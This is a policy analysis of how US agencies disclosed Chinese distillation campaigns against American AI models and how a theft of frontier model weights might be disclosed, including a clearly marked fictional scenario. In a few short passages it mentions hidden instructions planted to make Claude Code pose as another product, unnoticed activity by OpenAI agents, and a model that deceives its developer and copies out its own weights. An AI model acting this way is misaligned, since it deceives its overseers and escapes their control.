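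The Medicare case also reversed the usual order of notification. In Salt Typhoon, the FBI identified the malicious activity and told the carriers. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew of the intrusion at least ten days before the government did, and the government depended on the company to learn of it. OpenAI had announced its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day of tracing it, but by then the victim had already told the public that something was wrong.

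### Six companies accused of distillation

On 8 September 2026, two days before the Medicare report, American agencies published their most detailed account so far of Chinese activity against AI developers. It concerned distillation, in which a company sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers and any reasoning the model shows, and trains its own model to produce similar text. This copies some of the stronger model's abilities without access to its weights.

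Distillation is common and often legitimate, as the NSA, CISA and FBI acknowledge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They complain that six Chinese companies did it on a huge scale while evading restrictions and breaking the American companies' terms of use. They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through millions of requests since at least late 2024.

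According to the agencies, the companies get around bans on Chinese customers through resellers known as "transfer stations". A reseller spreads requests among a pool of premium accounts, so that each account looks like one busy customer and blocking one disrupts little. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists possible signs of such a pool, including accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately.

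American developers accused Chinese AI companies of distillation before the White House did. OpenAI said early in 2025 that it had been banning accounts it suspected of distillation, with DeepSeek among the companies it investigated, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax early in 2026, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. On 23 April 2026, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

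The matter was therefore already public when the advisory came out, but the advisory differed sharply from what the FBI and CISA, two of the agencies that issued it, had said about the carriers.

| Point | Joint statements on Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Advisory on distillation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it | Unnamed actors "affiliated with" China | Six named companies |
| Chinese government's role | Affiliation with the hackers | "Likely" awareness |
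| Victims | "Multiple telecommunications companies" | Versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, listed by name |
| Delay | 30 and 49 days after the first press report | About 19 months after OpenAI's complaint, and several months after Anthropic's |
| Political calendar | 11 days before and 8 days after a US election | Weeks before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping |

Officials had several reasons to be more open this time. At least two of the American developers had already gone public, so naming their models exposed nobody. Being copied is also less embarrassing than being broken into, and can suggest that a product is good. The advisory fits the pattern of Salt Typhoon, where officials seemed to leave it to companies to identify themselves as victims. The advisory was also commercially useful to the developers, whose Chinese rivals sell cheaper models.

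The accusation against Beijing is weaker than the one over Salt Typhoon. The agencies say that Chinese officials probably knew about the distillation, but not that the government ordered or paid for it.

### How well the advisory holds up

The agencies were specific enough that outsiders can check some of their claims, which was nearly impossible with the 2024 statements. Some of the claims are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 models came out after that. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period in which the agencies say the distillation took place.

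DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. But readers could easily conclude that the original R1, which unsettled the stock market, was trained using models that did not yet exist. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, but OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to download, so its inclusion is not evidence of evasion.

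The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on data. The agencies were right that the figure does not show the total cost, but DeepSeek had not claimed that it did.

The agencies' largest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". The amount of data doesn't settle this. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion distilled tokens would have made up less than 0.1 per cent, but a small set of well-chosen examples can matter much more than its size suggests, especially late in training, when a model learns to reason through problems. The claim depends on what the companies did with the data,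 which American developers can't see from their own logs. The agencies may know from intelligence, but in their section on attribution they mostly assert the claim.

The narrower allegations seem better supported. Anthropic could have seen for itself that MiniMax planted hidden instructions to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, behave as if it were a MiniMax product, and the agencies report this too. Companies outside China also use distillation. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. The agencies list xAI's Grok among the victims.

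One of the recommendations creates a small disclosure problem. The agencies advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, and Help Net Security adds that developers can move suspected accounts to a weaker model without telling them. Secrecy makes sense against a real distiller, who would otherwise change accounts. But a hospital or research group that runs automated requests all night might look similar, and would receive worse answers without knowing why.

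### China's reply and the summit

China's foreign ministry responded within a day. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The denial resembled the one about Salt Typhoon, but this time Chinese officials did not address the specific claims made against China. The four companies the Associated Press contacted did not immediately respond. Ten days after the advisory, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

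The Associated Press noted that Trump and Xi were due to meet later that month and were likely to discuss AI. Axios had raised the same issue in April, when the White House memo appeared shortly before Trump's planned visit to Beijing. The accusations may have been timed to add pressure before the meetings, but no official has said so, and the developers' complaints had been building since early 2025. If they were, there is little sign of what the United States gained. The latest accusation did not prevent an agreement, since the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China on 25 September.

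In a joint report dated 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners found that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models. They added that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models, a point the September advisory had not stressed. The report has a classified annex, so some of the supporting evidence may again not be public.

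### What is known about stolen weights

A company that distills another company's model can imitate some of its abilities, but a company that stole the weights would have the model itself and could remove the safeguards and run it in secret. No government or developer has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time.

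The best-known losses of model weights were leaks. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, an early model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive said a customer's employee had leaked it. The public learned of both leaks immediately because the leakers published what they had taken. A spy agency would have good reason to keep a stolen model secret, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often weights are taken.

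In another case, a federal jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken confidential documents on Google's AI chips and supercomputers while involved with companies in China. The case became public through an indictment in March 2024, and it shows that prosecution can reveal details that companies and intelligence agencies would not choose to publish.

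The distillation campaigns are weak evidence that the accused companies didn't have the weights of the models they were copying. A company with a copy of Claude would not need disguised accounts to query it, and the agencies say Z.AI was still collecting data from recent American models by mid-2026. But a Chinese intelligence service might have weights that it doesn't share with commercial developers, and a company that did have the weights might keep sending requests as cover.

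Past breaches may also be a poor guide to the next few years. Lohn (2026) told a congressional advisory commission in April that China had until recently had limited reasons to steal AI, but that this was changing because the leading models now offer an advantage in hacking. He gave the example of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model the company had not released to the public. China could not test Mythos as a customer, so it would have to steal the model to learn its capabilities. Lohn added that AI companies hold thousands of newly found software flaws, which makes them attractive targets even to a thief with no interest in the weights. His argument concerns motive and doesn't show that such a theft has happened or would succeed.

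On 29 April 2026 the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies to ask how they detect and guard against Chinese espionage and whether they notify the government, according to *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) stresses the senators' concern about employees with ties to China, who might be able to spy without hacking. The senators asked for answers by 20 May.

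On 30 September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get illegal access to their models' weights, and for details of their defences. Reuters obtained the letters. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French version of its story by Alper, reports Khanna's warning that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click. It adds that few cases are known in which malicious actors have stolen weights.

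Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately responded to Reuters, and no company is publicly known to have answered Khanna since. His question covers failed attempts as well as thefts, so a full answer would show how often intruders try, which no developer has published. Intruders could also learn from a public answer which attempts the companies had noticed, so the companies have a fair reason to answer in confidence. Khanna is in the minority and can't compel a reply. Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee and has more power to press for one, but there is no public sign that he has used it.

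## How a managed disclosure of stolen model weights might unfold

No government has announced that a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights, so any account of such an announcement is a projection. Salt Typhoon is the nearest American precedent, though it is misleading in some respects.

### What would carry over from the telecom case

The FBI would probably lead the investigation, with help from CISA and the NSA, and China would be the first suspect. The victim would again be a private company whose lawyers know that customers and shareholders can use any admission in a lawsuit. Officials would probably leave the AI developer to identify itself at first, as they did with the carriers in 2024. The public might well hear of the theft from unnamed sources before the government or the company said anything.

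The evidence would probably be patchy too. An intruder who reached the server holding the weights may not have copied them, and the proof lies in records of outgoing traffic, which intruders delete. Investigators could spend weeks unsure whether the weights had been stolen. That uncertainty would be a good reason to word any disclosure cautiously, but it would also be a convenient excuse for saying nothing.

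### What would not

The longer the Salt Typhoon hackers stayed inside a wiretap system, the more they learned, and evicting them would have stopped that. A thief of model weights, however, needs to copy them only once. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte, which would take about two and a quarter hours to copy out over a connection of one gigabit per second. A thief who used a hundredth of that speed to avoid notice would need a little over nine days.

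The copying might be over before anyone noticed, and removing the intruders would not recover a copy already on a server in China. The best technical argument for secrecy in 2024 was that publicity would alert the hackers before the carriers could remove them all at once. That argument has little force for a model that has already been copied, but it has some for the next model, because the same intruders may still be inside waiting for it. In December 2024, Jeff Greene of CISA said in ABC News' *FBI tells telecom firms to boost security following wide-ranging Chinese hacking campaign* that officials had no illusion that the telecom hackers would stay away once the carriers had removed them. Secrecy could give a developer time to close the intruders' way in, which might take weeks.

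The theft of weights alone would also not create a duty to notify a million subscribers, like the one the FBI and the carriers passed back and forth, because weights are not a file of customer details. That duty would arise only if the intruders took customers' conversations as well. If they also took the developer's list of newly found software flaws, a target that Andrew Lohn had described to Congress's advisers, someone would need to quickly tell the makers of the affected software which flaws were on it, and there would be few enough of them to reach by telephone.

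An unnamed victim would be easy to identify because there are so few frontier developers. In September 2026, Ro Khanna wrote to five companies to ask about attempts to steal weights. If a newspaper reported that one of the five had lost a model, reporters would call all of them, and four denials would identify the fifth as the victim. The public could not identify the nine carriers in the White House's count this way, and two of them may still be unknown. This process would be unfair to any developer that refused on principle to comment, since its silence would look like an admission. A denial could also be wrong if the developer had not searched thoroughly. OpenAI did not notice its own agents' activity of May 2026 until an outside researcher did.

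Other developers would need the facts within days, because the same method could work against them. After the joint statement of November 2024, the security consultant John Bambenek told SC Media's *FBI and CISA warn of continued cyberattacks on US telecoms* (2024) that it said little more than October's. He advised other likely targets to build a relationship with CISA so that they could receive more specific help. Opinions differ on how well such relationships worked for the carriers. SC Media's *US ill-prepared for Salt Typhoon infiltration, say sources*, a summary of a CyberScoop investigation, reports that former officials blame poor coordination between government and industry, while Dave DeWalt, a security investor who sits on a federal telecom advisory committee, calls CISA's integration with the industry "pretty good". Coordination after a theft of model weights would be a much smaller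 job, with five companies to reach.

Allied governments would want to know just as quickly, since a stolen model with its safeguards removed could help hackers attack their networks too. In the telecom case, Australia, Canada and New Zealand co-signed the December 2024 guidance ten weeks after the first news report.

### The rules that would apply

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If a spy agency copied a model and ran it quietly, nobody would be injured and the developer would not have to report the theft. The law sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger, but the deadline applies only to critical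 safety incidents, so a theft that created danger without causing death or injury would not trigger it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now has the same condition (New York State Senate, 2026). According to the National Law Review, the version signed in December 2025 made theft of weights reportable within 72 hours if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the amendment of March 2026 as bringing the act closer to California's law. The amendment removed a duty that could have covered ordinary espionage.

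Illinois lawmakers passed a bill in June 2026, and an earlier version published by the Illinois General Assembly contains the same condition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the bill the third state law based on this template, though the governor had not yet acted on it when the firm wrote.

California and New York also require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Oddly, a developer could therefore have to report a model that tricked it and copied out its own weights, but would not have to report a spy who stole the same weights.

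The European Union takes a broader view in its code of practice for general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it helps companies comply with the binding rules of the AI Act. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists the theft of model weights among the serious incidents that signatories must report. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice Key Takeaways* gives a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the report must cover the timeline, the harm and the root cause. Signatories then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It isn't obvious when a theft of weights is resolved,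 since the thief still has a copy.

Item 1.05, the securities rule on material cyber incidents, is the only one of these rules that would produce a prompt public report. It applies to listed companies, including Google's parent and Meta. Anthropic seems to have joined them in November 2026, when the Australian technology site iTnews published *Anthropic hits US$2 trillion market value in debut* (2026). If Anthropic's shares trade on an American exchange, the rule now covers it too. Private developers have no such duty, and OpenAI had none when a hacker copied details of its technology in 2023.

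| Rule | Does theft without injury count? | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | 72 hours from a finding or reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 |
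| EU code of practice | Yes | 5 days | The EU's AI Office | No public report at this stage |
| Item 1.05 | Yes, if material | 4 business days after the company judges it material; the Attorney General can grant a delay | Investors, through the SEC | The report itself |

Reports to California and New York are exempt from those states' public-records laws. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lets the receiving office share them with other government bodies, and California may send them to the federal government. So even if a state report was due, customers and other companies would not see it.

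The state laws could still bring a theft to light indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. They must also publish any material change to that document within 30 days, with a justification, so a developer that rebuilt its defences after a theft might have to publish the change. It could redact details to protect national security, but would have to describe the kind of material removed, as far as security allowed. The Illinois bill adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, and an auditor checking how a company protects its weights might discover a theft.

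California and New York also forbid false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A flat denial after a known theft could break that rule. Saying, as the carriers did, that there was "no evidence" of theft probably would not, because both laws excuse reasonable statements made in good faith. New York's penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold.

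The company would have to report the theft under Item 1.05 only if it judged the theft material. According to Urgent Communications' *Is Salt Typhoon a material threat to telecom?* (2024), T-Mobile, Verizon, AT&T and Comcast already list cyberattacks among the general risks in their filings. An AI developer could point to similar warnings and argue that a stolen copy in China doesn't stop it from selling subscriptions in the United States. The likely effect on its share price makes that argument harder to defend. DeepSeek's R1 unsettled the stock market in 2025, and news that a Chinese agency held a leading American model could easily do the same.

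### One scenario, step by step

Suppose Alder, a fictional publicly traded American developer, has signed the EU code. The deadlines below come from the rules and the comparisons come from Salt Typhoon, but the events are guesses.

On Monday 1 March 2027, Alder's engineers find that an administrator's account sent about a terabyte out of the network in small pieces during February. That matches the size of the company's newest model, and the logs for two of the days are missing. Alder calls the FBI that evening. None of the rules in the table requires this, but a company that sells to federal agencies would find it hard to explain later why it had kept quiet.

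The FBI asks Alder to tell nobody while agents trace the account. It also warns the other four developers privately, so they don't learn of the danger from a newspaper, as some large telecom companies did in 2024. The request for secrecy soon conflicts with the EU code, which requires Alder to inform the AI Office by Saturday 6 March. The Attorney General can delay a report to American investors but can't change the EU deadline. Alder sends the AI Office a short report on Friday. From then on, a group of European officials also knows, and the US government can no longer control the secret by itself.

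No report is due to California or New York, because nobody has been hurt.

On Monday 8 March, Alder judges the theft material, which makes its public report due on Friday the 12th. It requests a delay through the FBI, and the Justice Department grants a 30-day delay on the 11th. This is quick but plausible, since AT&T received its first delay in 2024 about three weeks after learning of its data theft. By the end of March, Alder has replaced its administrators' passwords and closed the route the thieves used. This removes most of the operational reason for secrecy, but the delay still has more than a week to run.

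On Wednesday 7 April, a newspaper reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that hackers working for China copied a leading American AI model. It does not name the company. Three of Alder's rivals deny that evening that they were the victim, and the fourth does so the next morning. Alder declines to comment, and everyone concludes that it was the victim.

The date of the leak is the weakest guess in the scenario. The press took about four months to report Salt Typhoon after the FBI began investigating, and 15 months to report the OpenAI breach of 2023. More people in more capitals would know about Alder, including officials in Brussels and security staff at four rivals, so a shorter interval seems likely, though the scenario's 37 days may still be too short.

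On 8 April the Justice Department tells Alder that the reason for delay has lapsed, which gives the company four business days to report. The FBI and CISA publish a joint statement on the 9th. If it followed the pattern of 2024, it would confirm that actors affiliated with China gained access to an American AI company and copied "certain information", which could mean weights, training code or staff email. The statement would not name the company or the model, although the company's identity would already be widely known.

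Alder files its Item 1.05 report on Wednesday 14 April. Because the rule requires details such as scope and timing, Alder discloses more than the government did. It also says in a press statement that it has no evidence of access to customers' data. This may well be true, but it is irrelevant, as Verizon's reassurance about bank details was.

| Event | Days after the first press report, Salt Typhoon | Same pace from 7 April 2027 | Projected for Alder | What changes the interval |
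|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press or rivals make the victim known | 10 | 17 April | 8 April | Only five plausible victims |
| First joint statement | 30 | 7 May | 9 April | The victim is already obvious, and investors and allies want answers |
| Fuller joint statement | 49 | 26 May | Late May | Little; investigators still need time to assess the damage |
| Victim speaks publicly | 94 (AT&T and Verizon) | 10 July | 14 April | Item 1.05 |
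| Public technical advisory | 336 | 8 March 2028 | Early 2028, or never | Officials can brief a handful of developers in private |

Because there are so few developers, an unnamed victim would be easy to guess, but officials would also be under much less pressure to publish a technical document. The telecom advisory of August 2025 had to reach network engineers in many countries, while officials could brief the security teams of five developers in one room. The public might then never learn how the thieves got in. The agencies could use the format of their September 2026 distillation advisory for a public warning, but that advisory took a long time to appear, which gives no reason to expect a quick one about stolen weights.

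Several changes to the scenario would slow disclosure. If Alder were private, or judged the theft immaterial, it would not have to file a public report and could wait, as AT&T and Verizon did in 2024. If nobody leaked and the Justice Department extended the delay to its 120-day limit, the report would not be due until 15 July, 136 days after Alder found the theft. And if the first hint came from American spies in China rather than from Alder's own logs, the government would know first and have far more control over the timing. That would be closer to Salt Typhoon, in which the FBI notified the carriers.

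### The argument for saying little

A defender of limited disclosure would say that officials should confirm as little as they can, and only when they must. On this view, publicity would leave investigators too little time to find every way into the network and would reveal how they learned of the theft. It could also push the two governments into a confrontation. Officials can instead privately tell the people who must act.

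The need for time is real, especially if the thieves might return for the next model, but Salt Typhoon doesn't show that long silences get hackers out of networks. In December 2025, more than a year after the first reports, Mark Warner complained that officials had given him conflicting accounts. Newsmax's *Sen. Warner* (2025), relaying the Financial Times, reports that the FBI called the networks "pretty clean" while other parts of the intelligence community insisted that the intrusions were continuing. This is not a fair test of secrecy, because newspapers had broken the story in September 2024. But the government withheld the carriers' names throughout, and officials still disagreed about whether the hackers were gone.

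The concern about sources is stronger. Suppose American intelligence learned of the theft by reading messages inside a Chinese laboratory, while the developer's logs showed nothing. Even a one-sentence confirmation would reveal to Beijing that someone was reading those messages. Securing the developer's network would not protect the source, so the case for silence could last for years. But that case applies less often than officials might claim. When the developer finds the theft itself, as Alder does, a statement can rest on the developer's records, and officials need not mention anything else they know.

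Outsiders cannot tell which kind of case they are in, so the argument is easy to abuse. Item 1.05 partly remedies this by requiring a written finding from the Attorney General and limiting how long the delay can last. No such limit applied when the FBI and CISA stayed silent in 2024, and none would apply to a theft from a privately held developer.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, China steals an American developer's weights, the company tells the White House, and the president approves cyberattacks on the leading Chinese developer. Publicity could make such a confrontation more likely by making restraint look weak, but so could secrecy, by keeping the decision among a few advisers whom nobody outside can question. The distillation accusations of September 2026 did not derail talks with China, but copying a model's answers is a much smaller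 provocation than stealing the model.

Private warnings would work well for the other four developers, but not for everyone a stolen model might help somebody attack, because no one could list all the hospitals, water companies and small software firms in advance. Officials could tell those groups on the first day to fix known flaws faster without revealing a theft, just as they could have given the 2024 encryption advice on the first day. But organisations tend to postpone costly work when nobody explains the urgency.

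The phone-network report that CISA withheld shows how a managed disclosure can go wrong. According to CNA, its experts wrote in 2022 that the ease of compromising American networks from abroad was "not yet widely understood".

### The argument for saying more

The opposing case is that people and organisations can prepare only for dangers they know about, and that legislators can't fix rules whose failures they never see. Two further arguments are that the company and the government would both have reasons to play the theft down, and that the secret would come out anyway, probably in a garbled form.

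Individuals would gain less from the news than phone users did in 2024. Someone who learned about Salt Typhoon could switch to Signal that afternoon, but a person who learns that China has a copy of an American model has no equivalent step to take. Organisations would benefit most. A utility could decide whether to finish its security repairs this month or next year if it knew which model the thieves took, when they took it and how good the model was at hacking. A statement that mentioned only "certain information" would not help the utility make that decision.

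The point about legislators is weaker in Washington than in the states. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can receive classified briefings, and fuller public knowledge did not save the telecom security rules in 2025. The New York and California lawmakers who wrote the AI reporting laws don't ordinarily receive federal secrets. They chose to require reports of weight theft only when somebody is hurt. A confirmed theft would be the best evidence on whether that was wise, but under a managed disclosure they might have to rely on newspaper stories about it.

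Both the developer and government officials would have reasons to understate the loss. The developer's share price, its customers' trust and perhaps its next funding round would depend on how bad the theft sounded. Officials might want to protect an upcoming summit or avoid blame for failing to prevent the theft. Outsiders learned a good deal about Salt Typhoon from disagreements between the White House and the carriers. One company talking to one investigating agency would produce fewer disagreements. The report to Brussels would help somewhat, because a regulator with different interests would have its own account, even if it did not publish it.

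A theft of model weights would not necessarily become public on its own. OpenAI's breach stayed private for more than a year, and a theft known to only a few executives and agents might stay hidden much longer. After a first report, though, the victim could not stay anonymous for long. Officials who confirmed a theft without naming the developer would protect nobody and would leave four innocent companies under suspicion until each had denied it.

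The arguments support a delay of some weeks, with a written reason and an end date, while the developer closes the way in and the government warns other developers. They don't support continuing the silence after the reasons for it have lapsed, as happened in 2024. After the delay, a statement could name the developer, the model and the date of the copy, and leave out how anyone found out. The exception would be a theft that officials know about only through a source they cannot risk. The thieves would learn from the statement that someone had noticed the theft, but they would probably know that already because their passwords had stopped working.
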